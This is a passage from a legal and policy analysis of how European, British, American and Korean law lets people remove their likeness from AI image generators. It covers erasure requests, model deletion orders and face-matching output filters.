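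The Hamburg paper and the EDPB's opinion conflict less than they seem, since the paper covers only language models and the EDPB accepts that a particular model may be anonymous. But national authorities must take the utmost account of the opinion, so a regulator can now hardly dismiss a complaint on the ground that models never store personal data.

The Hamburg argument also applies poorly to image generators. Typing the actor's name into a generator takes seconds and is not an attack, and anyone who knows his face can check the result without seeing the training data. The point about fragments would also imply that a photograph of a person is not personal data, which is plainly wrong, because a single pixel carries no information about anybody either.

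The EDPB's test for whether a model is anonymous does little to help a private person. A model that can generate one recognisable actor is not anonymous, but that doesn't show that it holds anything about her. Her best argument is that membership inference might reveal that her photograph was in the training data. The EDPB lists this among the attacks that developers should test for, but it works poorly on large generators.

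A person whom a model was fine-tuned to imitate doesn't have trouble showing that the model contains her personal data. The European Data Protection Board's example of a model that can't be anonymous is one fine-tuned on a person's voice recordings to mimic the voice. A LoRA trained on her face does the same with her appearance.

Later documents mostly agree with the EDPB. CNIL (2025), the French data protection authority, points out that the GDPR often applies to models because they memorise training data, and is building a software library to test whether a model processes personal data. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the rights to access, rectification and erasure extend to information inside a model. In July 2026 the EDPB adopted draft guidelines on anonymisation. As Europrivacy summarises them, data are safely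 anonymous if nobody can isolate a person's record, link it to other data or infer anything about the person. If any of these is possible, further analysis is needed. A generator that draws the actor from his name would have difficulty meeting the last condition, because users could infer his appearance from its output.

### Two copyright rulings, one week apart

Courts have faced a similar question in copyright cases, where a rights holder may need to show that a model contains a copy of a work. In November 2025, judges in London and Munich reached opposite conclusions.

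In the London case, which concerned Stable Diffusion, Getty Images dropped its claim over the training itself because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom (Tobitt, 2025). Getty still argued that Stability AI was distributing an "infringing copy" in Britain, since making the weights there would have infringed its rights. The High Court rejected this argument, holding that a model that doesn't contain copies of the photographs is not an infringing copy of them (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

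The High Court judge in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* allowed Getty to appeal, calling the issue one "on which the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

The Munich case concerned song lyrics by nine German authors, which ChatGPT reproduced largely word for word in response to simple requests. GEMA, the society that collects their royalties, sued OpenAI. The court treated memorisation inside the model as a reproduction separate from the lyrics that the chatbot displayed (Meese 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). The exception for text and data mining covered the preparation of the training data but not the training. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the court ordered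 OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, and an appeal is pending at Munich's higher regional court.

The same Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, barring the music generator Suno from using certain songs, according to n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026). The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 file, which discard some detail but still contain the work. The comparison also weakens the Hamburg paper's argument that a model differs from an encrypted file because no key fully restores the training texts. The original can't be fully restored from a JPEG either, but a JPEG portrait is still personal data.

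Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the court in the OpenAI case stretched the meaning of reproduction. In his view, memorisation was a side effect of training, and treating it as copying undermines the purpose of the data mining exception. His objection has some force for a model that has memorised a handful of works out of millions, but less for one that returns the lyrics whenever a user asks.

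The London and Munich courts also heard different arguments. Getty argues on appeal that a model can be an infringing copy without containing a copy, so its case doesn't depend on evidence of memorisation, such as the 109 training images that Carlini and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion. In Munich, evidence of memorisation was decisive.

The copyright analogy helps the actor only up to a point. Copyright protects a particular work, but personal data is any information about a person, and the EDPB includes inaccurate information that a model has inferred. Suppose a generator can imitate him but has memorised none of his photographs. Under the London ruling it would not infringe copyright in the photographs, yet it would still hold information about his face. The Munich rulings mainly help people whose photographs a model has memorised, and they offer little on likeness itself. The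 court dismissed GEMA's claim that the chatbot had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

### Grounds for asking

Two of the grounds for erasure in Article 17 matter most for scraped photographs. The first applies when the developer had no lawful basis for using the photograph. The second applies when the person has objected under Article 21 and the developer has no overriding reason to continue.

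Consent is rarely the lawful basis, since a developer can't contact everyone in a web crawl. Companies rely instead on "legitimate interest", which requires them to weigh their own interests against those of the people concerned. The EDPB's 2024 opinion confirms that anyone whose data a company uses on this basis can object. The person must give reasons related to their own situation, and the company must then stop unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds for continuing. The actor might point to fake advertisements, and the private person might say that she never published the photographs.

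The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft adopted on 7 July 2026, shows how the weighing of interests might turn out. A text generator would generally pass if its developer uses only material that people have clearly made public, excludes protected works whose owners have opted out, limits memorisation and makes it easy to exercise rights. A company that collects voice recordings from the web to build a voice generator, with no measures against malicious reuse, would fail. An image generator that depicts real people by name, with no safeguards, looks much more like the voice generator.

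Under the draft, people's reasonable expectations also matter. Someone who posts a picture of herself on an open page is more likely to expect reuse than someone whose site blocks crawlers. A relative posted the private person's photographs and forgot about them, and the draft notes that people are sometimes unaware that their data are online at all. The private person therefore has a good argument that training on the photographs was unlawful.

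In the same draft, the EDPB acknowledges that a developer can't easily delete personal data from a model after training. It suggests that developers offer an opt-out list before they collect anything, though only as an extra measure that may tip the balance in their favour. For sensitive data, such as information about health, it would accept output filters for the time being and wants developers to consider unlearning in the longer term. (An ordinary photograph isn't automatically sensitive data, but a picture taken in a hospital ward might be.)

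privacyworld.blog's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026), a post by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, finds this inconsistent. A filter hides data that remain in the weights, so counting it in the developer's favour rewards effort rather than any reduction in the intrusion. The draft also borrows from a 2019 ruling, *GC and Others*, in which the Court of Justice let search engines deal with sensitive data when a person complains. A search engine can remove a result for one person and prove it, but a model offers nothing comparable. The criticism is fair, though the EDPB does present the ruling as relevant only where the processing resembles a search engine's. The consultation closed on 30 October 2026, according to the EDPB, so the final text may differ.

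If the training was unlawful, the consequences depend on who now runs the model. Under the EDPB's 2024 opinion, the national authority decides the original developer's case, while another company that deploys the model should have checked where the data came from and whether an authority or court had found an infringement. If the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to it. The Hamburg commissioner, by contrast, held that a violation in training never affects a company that only uses the model. Authorities can choose from a wide range of measures, including ordering a company to destroy a model.

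### Finding one person in the model

Article 11 doesn't require controllers to collect or keep extra information merely to answer requests if they have no need to know who the people in their data are. If they can show that they are unable to identify the person, the rights in Articles 15 to 20, including erasure, don't apply unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible. Article 11 fits developers of image generators well, since they train on billions of pictures and don't need to know who is in them.

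CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights*, published on 5 January 2026, is the most detailed official guidance on handling these requests. It accepts that developers can't currently find everything their model has memorised about a person without that person's help. The exception is a model whose purpose is to output someone's data, such as a LoRA trained to reproduce a particular person's likeness.

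In other cases, CNIL wants the developer to tell people what information would help find their data, such as a photograph, a username, a web page address, or prompts that seem to reveal it. The developer may use this information only to handle the request, and may ask for proof of identity only if it has reasonable doubts. It should then look for the person in the training data, if it still has that data, and test the model with a prepared set of prompts.

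The procedure is short for the actor, because typing his name into the model shows whether it can reproduce his likeness. The private person could send the developer the lake photograph and the address of the family page. The developer might find her photograph in its training data but get only images of strangers when it prompts the model. In that case, CNIL recommends that the developer confirm it used her photograph in training and tell her that the model may have retained it. She can't learn this from the model herself, so a request for access may be more useful to her than a request for erasure.

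A generator that searches the web for reference pictures complicates an erasure request, because the person's face may come from the search and not from the model's weights. CNIL asks people to distinguish the model from the system around it and to complain to whoever runs the part responsible, but few users could tell which part that is.

Graßhoff and colleagues worry that companies will use Article 11, and CNIL's concession about it, as a "dangerous loophole". A developer could end a request by saying that it can't identify anybody in its weights. CNIL makes this easier by not requiring developers to keep their training data, or a record of every web address, just to answer requests. Privacy law usually encourages developers to delete their pictures after training, but a developer that does so can no longer look for the private person or retrain without her.

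The rule has a reasonable purpose, however. Graßhoff and colleagues themselves note that auditing a model for one person may expose others, as a face search of a dataset does. CNIL's solution of letting the person supply the missing information seems about right if authorities enforce it. Under Article 12, the company can refuse only if it demonstrates that it can't identify the person. The right to object might survive on a literal reading, since Article 11 suspends Articles 15 to 20 but not Article 21. But Article 12 weakens this argument because it covers refusals of requests under Articles 15 to 22.

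### What counts as proportionate

CNIL thinks the law allows a developer to refuse some requests because of their cost. It weighs the sensitivity of the data, and the harm if the model reveals them, against the computing power, money, staff and environmental cost that the remedy would take. Two examples mark the ends of the scale:

- A language model trained on many public sources correctly tells users what certain public figures do. One of them asks for erasure from the model. Retraining would be very expensive, so the developer may in principle refuse.
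- An insurance model trained on real cases reveals how much one claimant received in a settlement. The claimant had not objected to being in the training data. The developer must in principle propose a solution.

An actor's case is probably closer to the claimant's, although a developer would cite the first example against him because he is a public figure. The model in that example gives accurate information about people's public roles, while a generator produces pictures of things he never did. CNIL counts false accusations of crime among the harms that can justify an objection, and a fake sexual or fraudulent image seems at least as serious.

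Graßhoff and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that people can demand full retraining under Article 17, despite its cost, because it is the only method with a proven guarantee. One person could then force the developer of Stable Diffusion to spend $600,000 on a training run, and the developers of larger models to spend far more. I doubt that many courts would go so far, because the GDPR has to coexist with other rights, including the freedom to run a business.

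CNIL's preferred compromise is periodic retraining, in which the developer handles erasure requests in batches. A company that weighed each request against the price of a full training run would refuse them all, even if each would cost little as part of a batch. An authority should therefore ask how many requests a developer has received before accepting that any one of them is disproportionate.

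The GDPR gives a company one month to respond to an erasure request, and two more if the requests are complex or numerous. Retraining a model of Stable Diffusion's size could fit within that time, so meeting the deadline depends more on money and planning than on computing time. If no retraining is due within the period, CNIL lets the developer use a filter until the next retraining. If the developer trained a new model every year, a person would be protected only by a filter for six months on average.

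Developers can also fall back on filters when retraining remains disproportionate, but only if they show that the filters are effective and that users can't get around them. CNIL prefers general rules, such as one that removes personal details from all output, to a blacklist of people who have complained, because a blacklist can reveal who is on it. For an image generator, the general rule might be never to depict a real person.

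CNIL names retraining and filters as the two main techniques but does not rule out others. A method such as UCE rewrites a name in under a minute, so a developer can't refuse to erase a name merely because retraining is expensive. The developer could still object that the edit damages the model's likenesses of other people or stops working after further training. Graßhoff and colleagues consider it unsettled how far such damage excuses a refusal.

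CNIL warns developers that, as unlearning improves, they may have to grant erasure requests they can now refuse. It doesn't tell them to reopen old requests unprompted, so an actor whose request was refused would probably have to ask again.

### Telling those who have copies

A successful erasure request binds only the controller who received it. Two provisions cover others who hold the data, and which one applies depends on how the data spread.

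| How the model or dataset spread | Provision | What the controller has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The company runs the model on its own servers | None needed for the weights | Update its own model |
| It supplied copies to particular customers | Article 19 | Notify each recipient of the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort |
| It published the model or dataset | Article 17(2) | Take reasonable steps, given the technology and cost, to inform other controllers that the person has asked for erasure |

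CNIL suggests ways to make notice possible, such as recording who downloads a dataset and using its licence to require users to pass deletions on. It also wants developers to encourage people to delete older versions of a model. For an openly published model, a notice on the download page may be about the most anyone can reasonably demand.

These duties are only to inform, and each recipient must then decide whether the GDPR requires it to erase. A company in Europe that built an app on the old checkpoint could hardly ignore a notice, but a hobbyist might never see it. The GDPR also exempts purely personal or household activity, so the hobbyist may claim that the regulation doesn't cover a LoRA on his own computer. He loses the exemption once he posts the file for anyone to download, and the site that hosts it can't claim the exemption at all.

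Article 19 requires notice of an erasure that the controller has carried out, and Article 17(2) requires notice of one that it is obliged to carry out. If a developer lawfully refuses to change the weights and installs a filter instead, it has erased nothing, so it seems to owe no notice to people who have copies of the model, and those copies lack the filter. CNIL partly closes this gap by asking the provider to give companies that deploy the model the means to filter it themselves.

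### Proposed amendments, Britain and California

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. One change would confirm that developing and running AI can be a legitimate interest, and would require developers to give people an unconditional right to object, so the actor would no longer have to give reasons. Another would allow leftover sensitive data in AI training, but developers would have to remove what they find or, if that took disproportionate effort, keep it out of the output. This would write CNIL's fallback into law for sensitive data.

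The Commission also wanted to specify that information isn't personal data for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if somebody else could. A developer might use this to argue that the private person's photographs are not personal data when it holds them. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged legislators not to adopt that change. The amendments have no legal force unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt them.

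Britain kept a close copy of the GDPR when it left the EU. In December 2024, after consultations on generative AI, its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, rejected an exemption for AI and said that models can themselves have data protection implications. Companies that rely on Article 11 must justify doing so and let people supply more information. The regulator also warned them not to assume that rulings about search engines carry over to generative AI, a more sceptical position than the one in the EDPB's draft.

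California has settled by statute whether a trained model can contain personal information, a question on which Hamburg and the EDPB disagreed. AB 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the state's consumer privacy act so that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems capable of outputting it. A generator that can produce the actor's likeness from his name fits that description more easily than most software.

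But the act's right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the consumer, and its definition of personal information excludes much lawfully public information. The actor's press photographs and the private person's family page would probably fall outside that right for one or both reasons. The stranger isn't a business, so the act doesn't apply to him. AB 1008 would mostly help someone who uploaded selfies to an app whose owner then trained a model on them.

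### Requests in practice

Many organisations handle deletion badly even when they can delete a row from a database. Zero Day Diary's *EDPB says right to erasure is still being undermined* (2026) summarises a coordinated inquiry by European authorities, which found weak procedures, inconsistent deletion, and difficulties with backups and anonymisation.

AI companies have tended to offer to change a model's output rather than the model itself. OpenAI told users in its privacy policy that it might be unable to correct a model's mistakes, and that they could instead ask it to remove their personal information from ChatGPT's output. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* mentions complaints against OpenAI over inaccurate data and its handling of requests for access and correction. The Austrian group noyb filed one of them in April 2024 on behalf of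 a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date, and that it could block it only by blocking all information about him.

Meta opened a form in 2023 for people who objected to its use of outside data in AI training. Artists who filled it in told Wired that the company asked them for evidence that their personal information appeared in its models' responses. CNIL also allows developers to ask people for prompts that reveal their data, but it expects developers to search their own training data too. Under Meta's approach, the actor could have sent a generated portrait of himself, but the private person would have had nothing to send, even if Meta had used all twelve of her photographs.

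## Orders to destroy models trained on people's faces

An erasure request concerns one person, and a developer may have grounds to refuse it. A regulator that finds a company gathered its training data unlawfully can issue a model deletion order, which requires the company to destroy the model it built on the data. The order covers everyone whose data the company used, and nobody has to request it.

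Of the three people, the private person would gain most from such an order, because she can't show that any generator learned her face and wouldn't have to. If a regulator made a developer destroy its generator for taking family photographs unlawfully, any trace of the two or three of hers it had used would be destroyed too, along with everything the model had learned from pictures that nobody objected to.

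The orders issued so far concern face recognition and payments rather than image generation, but their wording shows what a regulator could demand from an image generator's developer.

### Everalbum

Everalbum made Ever, an app for storing photographs. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and kept the photographs of people who had closed their accounts. According to Harvard's JOLT Digest, Everalbum had also added users' photographs to the training sets for face-recognition software that it sold to businesses and governments. The company settled in January 2021 without admitting or denying the allegations.

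The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photographs and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. The company had 90 days both to delete the face embeddings of users who had not expressly agreed to them and to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" using images or other biometric information from Ever's users.

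The phrase "in whole or in part" sets no minimum, so Everalbum would have to destroy a model trained on a million licensed portraits and one Ever user's selfie. The company could keep users' embeddings if they consented, but the clause on models has no such exception. It could still keep its active users' photographs and, with their express consent, train a new model on them.

The clause also depends on who supplied a photograph, not on who is in it. If a relative of the private person had stored the lake photograph in Ever, the clause would have covered a model trained on it, even though the private person had never used the app. The same wording puts her at a disadvantage in the clause on embeddings, because the relative's consent counted, not hers, even for an embedding of her face.

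The Everalbum settlement seems to be the first case about faces in which the FTC required a company to delete intellectual property developed with unlawfully obtained data. Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021) wrote that it appeared to be the first such case of any kind. But the FTC's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm that collected information through a Facebook app, already covered algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from that information, according to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*.

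Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. Seeing the company's later compliance report would normally have required a freedom of information request, but the FTC agreed to publish it after a privacy group objected, according to World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*.

In its 2022 report, filed under its new name, Paravision, the company confirmed in one sentence that it had made the deletions and told the FTC on time. It didn't say how many models it destroyed or how it decided which ones the order covered. Paravision says it trained the technology it now sells only on public datasets, pictures of consenting employees, and images from foreign suppliers whose contracts require them to obtain consent. But people in public datasets, such as MS-Celeb-1M, the celebrity collection that Microsoft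 withdrew, often haven't consented. Paravision doesn't name the public datasets it used.

### Rite Aid

In December 2023 the FTC settled with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. Two outside companies helped it build a database of tens of thousands of pictures, many of them blurry frames from security cameras. The system produced thousands of false matches, which led employees to follow, search or publicly accuse innocent customers.

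The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. It also required the chain to delete the images and any algorithms or other products developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. The Everalbum order had no clause about third parties. Such a clause makes sense for a retailer, whose suppliers may well hold both the images and the software, but it only requires Rite Aid to give the instruction. A supplier that ignored the instruction would not itself break the order unless it was acting together with Rite Aid.

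The FTC objected mainly to Rite Aid's careless use of the technology, so a deletion order can follow from harmful use of a system as well as from deception about where the pictures came from. EPIC, an American privacy group, welcomed the order as essential protection in *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies*. Rite Aid was in bankruptcy at the time, and the order still needed court approval. No report comparable to Paravision's seems to be public.

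### OkCupid and Clarifai

The third case began in 2014, when Matthew Zeiler, founder of the image-recognition company Clarifai, asked a co-founder of the dating site OkCupid for access to its data. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. The FTC alleged that OkCupid handed over nearly three million users' photographs, along with location and other information, although its privacy policy ruled out such sharing. OkCupid set no contractual limits on how Clarifai could use the data.

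The FTC filed its complaint and a settlement on 30 March 2026. Its *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) prohibits OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas from misrepresenting how they collect, use, share, delete or protect personal information, and what their privacy controls do. The order lasts 20 years, and the companies must keep records, file a compliance report after a year and accept monitoring. It doesn't require anyone to delete a photograph or a model, and Clarifai is not a party to it.

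Clarifai deleted the data anyway, after holding the photographs for twelve years. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, which draws on Reuters, the company certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April. On 16 April it told the office of Representative Lori Trahan that it had deleted any models trained on the data and had not shared the data with anyone. It didn't say how long those models had been in use.

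Unlike Everalbum, Clarifai is under no published order that defines which models count as trained on the data, sets a deadline, or lets the FTC inspect its records for the next two decades. If Clarifai kept a model it had developed from one of the deleted ones, it might consider that model outside its promise, and an OkCupid user would have no order to cite in response. Trahan called the deletion a step in the right direction but thought the FTC should never have settled for less.

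A stronger order against OkCupid might not have helped. OkCupid didn't have the models, so the Everalbum wording would have required nothing of it. The Rite Aid wording would have made it write to Clarifai, with no contract to back up the request. Only an order against Clarifai would have bound Clarifai, and the FTC didn't accuse it of anything. The Next Web explains that Clarifai had merely received the data on request, which is an odd defence because Clarifai made the request.

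### The Korean order against Alipay

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) acted against Alipay, a payment company that had received data on users of Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service, without proper consent (PIPC, 2025). Alipay used the data to build a model that scored how likely each customer was to have too little money for purchases in Apple's App Store. To help build it, Kakao Pay sent information about some 16 million users on three occasions in 2018. It then sent data every day until May 2024, eventually covering about 40 million people, fewer than a fifth of whom used Apple devices.

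In January 2025 the PIPC fined Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won (about $4.2 million) and Apple 2.4 billion won. It ordered Alipay to destroy the model, saying this addressed the root cause of the violations. If the FTC had taken the same approach, it would have fined OkCupid and ordered Clarifai to destroy its models.

Kakao Pay challenged the sanctions against it and lost in the Seoul Administrative Court on 11 June 2026. According to Sung's *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (2026), the court reasoned that users' consent to identity checks and billing did not extend to scoring by another company. Kakao Pay was considering an appeal, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat*. The case did not concern the order against Alipay, and there seems to be no public confirmation that Alipay destroyed the model.

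The Korean case involved payment records, not faces, but its reasoning would apply fairly easily to a generator, because the PIPC relied on the unlawful transfer of the data and not on anything the model revealed about a particular customer.

### Clearview AI

European regulators have issued their toughest orders on facial data against Clearview AI, an American company that copied billions of photographs from websites and social media. It computed an embedding of each face so that police can search the collection with a photograph of a suspect. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete its data on people in their territory. The Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024.

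These orders targeted the database, not the model that computes the embeddings. This is the right target for the people concerned, since the model can match a suspect only to photographs in the database. If Clearview deleted the private person's entry, a search would not find her unless the company's software collected the family page again, so the regulators also told Clearview to stop collecting.

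Clearview appears to have largely ignored the orders against it. France's CNIL gave it two months to comply and set a penalty of €100,000 for each day after that. In 2023 the CNIL concluded that the company had sent no proof of compliance and ordered it to pay another €5.2 million. The Dutch authority found in 2024 that earlier fines had not changed the company's conduct, and began looking at whether its directors could be personally liable. Clearview argues that European law doesn't apply to it because it has no office or customers in the European Union. Britain also fined the company and ordered deletion in 2022. Clearview won its first appeal there in 2023, but in October 2025 a higher tribunal largely sided with the regulator.

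Even a willing company would struggle to follow an order limited to one country, because a photograph rarely shows where its subject lives. To be sure of deleting the data of everyone in France, Clearview would also have to delete the data of a great many people elsewhere. The bigger difference from Everalbum is that Everalbum had its office in San Francisco and had to answer to its home regulator, while a European authority has little to seize from a company with no European business.

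### No order yet against an image generator

No authority appears to have ordered a company to destroy or retrain an image generator, although the EDPB accepted in a 2024 opinion that European authorities can order a model's destruction. The closest court ruling is probably the Munich one on song lyrics, which concerns a language model.

xAI's Grok, a chatbot that can also make pictures, is the most likely candidate for a first order. In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which leads on the case for the whole European Union, went to court over the use of Europeans' public posts on X to train Grok. It was the first time that it had used its emergency powers in this way. X agreed to stop using posts collected between 7 May and 1 August 2024, and in September it made the promise permanent, as Euronews (2024) reported. The promise concerned the posts. X did not undertake to destroy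 any model that had already learned from them.

The same regulator opened a formal inquiry in April 2025 into whether X had lawfully used those posts for training. The Data Protection Commission said the inquiry covered Grok's language models, so a finding against X might not apply to the image generator. The Data Protection Commission (2026) announced a second inquiry in February into sexualised pictures of real people, including children, that users made with Grok. Neither inquiry seems to have produced a published decision.

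Private plaintiffs have since alleged more than the regulators did. On 26 August 2026, a survivor of child sexual abuse filed a proposed class action in California claiming that xAI trained Grok on images of her abuse. According to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos*, the complaint infers that Grok probably learned from these images because people have posted them on X, whose terms allow anything posted there to be used for training. The complaint also says that known hash values of her images have turned up in deepfakes made with Grok.

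The inference from the terms is plausible but indirect, since X may filter out known abuse images before training. The hashes are weaker evidence of training than they seem. An exact hash of an old file can't match a newly generated picture. A more tolerant fingerprint, like PhotoDNA's, might match one, but the most likely reason would be that somebody uploaded the original and had Grok alter it. That would be a grave wrong, but it wouldn't show anything about the training data. If the case goes ahead, xAI may have to disclose what it trained on, which outsiders can't currently check.

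The plaintiffs want damages and injunctions against further abuse images. Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026) reports that they also want xAI to destroy all the abuse images it allegedly generated. Neither account mentions a demand to destroy the model. If the training claim is right, deleting the generated images would leave the model in use.

The evidence about training data is better in another Californian case. In July 2026, plaintiffs who were already suing xAI added Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, as a defendant (Michigan Public, 2026). Their lawyers, Lieff Cabraser, allege that Stability AI trained early models on a dataset known to contain abuse images. Stanford researchers found links to such images in LAION-5B, which supports the allegation but doesn't prove that the pictures were used in training. The plaintiffs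 also claim that Stability AI loosened its safety restrictions after a more restricted version proved unpopular. If so, the company had already voluntarily trained a cleaner model, then dropped it because customers preferred the old one.

The suit seeks damages and an injunction for people whose childhood photographs were turned into sexual images by users of Grok or of apps built on Stability AI's models. It therefore defines its classes by what the models produced, not by whose pictures trained them. A court could rule for every member without deciding whether the models' weights must be destroyed.

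### How much a deletion order achieves

Once a company destroys a copy of a model, that copy can't generate anyone's likeness again. By contrast, some models from which celebrities had been erased could generate them again after further training. If the company then trains a replacement without the unlawful pictures, it has done exact unlearning for everyone in them at once. It doesn't have to search for each person's photographs, provided that it can tell which source they came from.

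The deterrence argument for deletion is that a company shouldn't profit from data it had no right to. World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement* reports that Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, defended the Everalbum order on these grounds. *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that deletion takes away the asset a developer hopes to sell. Deletion matters more in the United States because, as The Next Web notes, the FTC can't fine a company for a violation like OkCupid's. It can seek civil penalties only if the company later breaks the order.

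The developer's loss may be modest. At $600,000, retraining Stable Diffusion would cost about a seventh of Kakao Pay's fine. Models also lose value quickly, and regulators act slowly. Alipay's model was over six years old when the PIPC ordered it destroyed, and any model Clarifai built in 2014 can't have been worth much by 2026. A year after its order, Paravision wrote that independent tests ranked its technology among the best in the world. It had lost some models but kept its engineers, its methods and whatever it had earned before the order. An order issued within months of a generator's release would cost the developer far more, particularly if training had cost many millions.

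Destroying a model might hurt its lawful users most. Under the Everalbum wording, a few thousand unlawful pictures among 2.3 billion would be enough to require the destruction of a generator and every product that depended on it. That seems excessive if the developer made an honest mistake and can retrain within weeks. Hutson and colleagues would reserve destruction for serious violations, and a regulator could reduce the disruption by letting the old model run until its replacement is ready. People whose pictures were used to train the old model would then be exposed to it for longer, which is harder to justify for abuse images than for press photographs of an actor.

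Verification depends heavily on trust, because nobody can prove that a file no longer exists and a copy of a checkpoint fits on a memory stick. The FTC can demand records from Everalbum within ten days, interview its staff and pose as a customer, and a false sworn statement is a crime. Companies do break orders. In the Rite Aid case, the FTC also alleged that the chain had violated a 2010 data security order, partly by assessing suppliers orally and keeping no records of the results. A disgruntled employee is probably more likely than an inspection to expose a hidden copy.

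An order also binds the company and those acting with it, but not other people who downloaded its model. Paravision sold its software to a limited number of customers, whom it could at least identify. An order to destroy Stable Diffusion 1.5 would have achieved no more for the actor than Runway's voluntary removal did. If a generator is going to be published openly, an order therefore has to come before release to achieve much, and regulators seldom know by then what is in the training data.

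This remedy helps least when a stranger has trained a LoRA on someone's face, because no regulator is likely to send a deletion order to a private individual. The targeted person's best hope is an order against a business that sells such models or a site that hosts them, worded to cover every file built in part from her photographs.

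## Blocking the likeness at the point of output

A company that runs a generator on its own servers can block someone's likeness without changing the model's weights by adding an output filter, which stops certain requests or results. A filter costs far less than retraining and can also block likenesses made from uploaded photographs, which retraining can't.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes three safety checks around the company's image model. They cover the user's request before an image is generated, any images the user uploads, and the finished image before the user sees it. The successor model of September 2026 builds on the same foundations and adds safeguards, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026). These checks look for breaches of the company's rules. To protect a particular person at the same three points, a service would also need that person's name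 or face to compare against.

### Refusing a name

The simplest check is a list of blocked names. When the actor's name appears in a prompt, the service refuses the request or replaces the name with "a man" before the prompt reaches the model. A user can evade this check by misspelling the name. Comparing embeddings instead of letters would catch many variants. Stable Diffusion's text encoder places the two spellings of Thandiwe Newton's name much closer together than the names of two different actresses, so a well-chosen similarity threshold would catch the alternate spelling without blocking other people's names. It would not catch a user who describes the actor's best-known role instead of giving a name.

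Filtering prompts by name does more harm than good when the person is private. The model draws a stranger when given her name, so blocking the name doesn't protect her likeness, and the filter would refuse requests for images of anyone else with that name. The filter also fails when a user uploads her photograph and asks for "this woman" on a beach.

### Matching a face

Matching faces avoids the problem of names. The software finds each face in a picture, rotates and scales it so that the eyes and mouth are in standard positions, and turns it into an embedding. It then compares this embedding with that of each person on the list and reports a match if any similarity passes a cut-off.

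The length of the list matters as much as the quality of the software. If the software wrongly matches two different people with probability f, and the list has N faces, the chance that it flags somebody who isn't on the list is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

because the face has to avoid a false match N times in a row. With 100,000 enrolled faces and one false match per million comparisons, that is 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

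| Enrolled faces | One false match per million comparisons | One false match per ten million comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 63.2% | 9.5% |

Wrongly blocking even 1% of pictures adds up to a lot on a popular service. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) puts the company's output at more than 3 billion images a week. If one in ten of them showed the face of one person who wasn't on the list, a filter with 100,000 enrolled faces would wrongly block about 3 million pictures a week at the better error rate and 28 million at the worse one. Reducing the share of these pictures wrongly blocked to 0.1% would require the software to make no more than one mistake per 100 million comparisons.

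The formula wrongly assumes that mistakes are random. Somebody who closely resembles an enrolled person will probably get a refusal nearly every time, and most other people will never get one. A 9.5% rate is therefore closer to preventing one person in ten from editing their own photographs than to refusing everybody one time in ten. The mistakes may also affect women and Black and Asian people more, since the similarity scores in Alper and colleagues' study were less reliable for them.

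A stricter cut-off wrongly blocks fewer images of strangers but misses more images of the people on the list. Verma and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.46. Raising it to 0.52 would still catch most uploaded photographs of the actor but would let through many generated portraits that his fans would recognise, since even the best imitations scored only about 0.5. A service that can run only one face check should probably run it on the uploads.

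### A register of people who asked to be forgotten

To refuse a person's face, a service has to keep a biometric record of it for as long as she wants the protection, even though she asked the company to stop using her likeness. If she later asks the service to erase the record, the filter stops working for her. The service also has to compute an embedding for every face that anybody uploads, including the faces of people who never objected.

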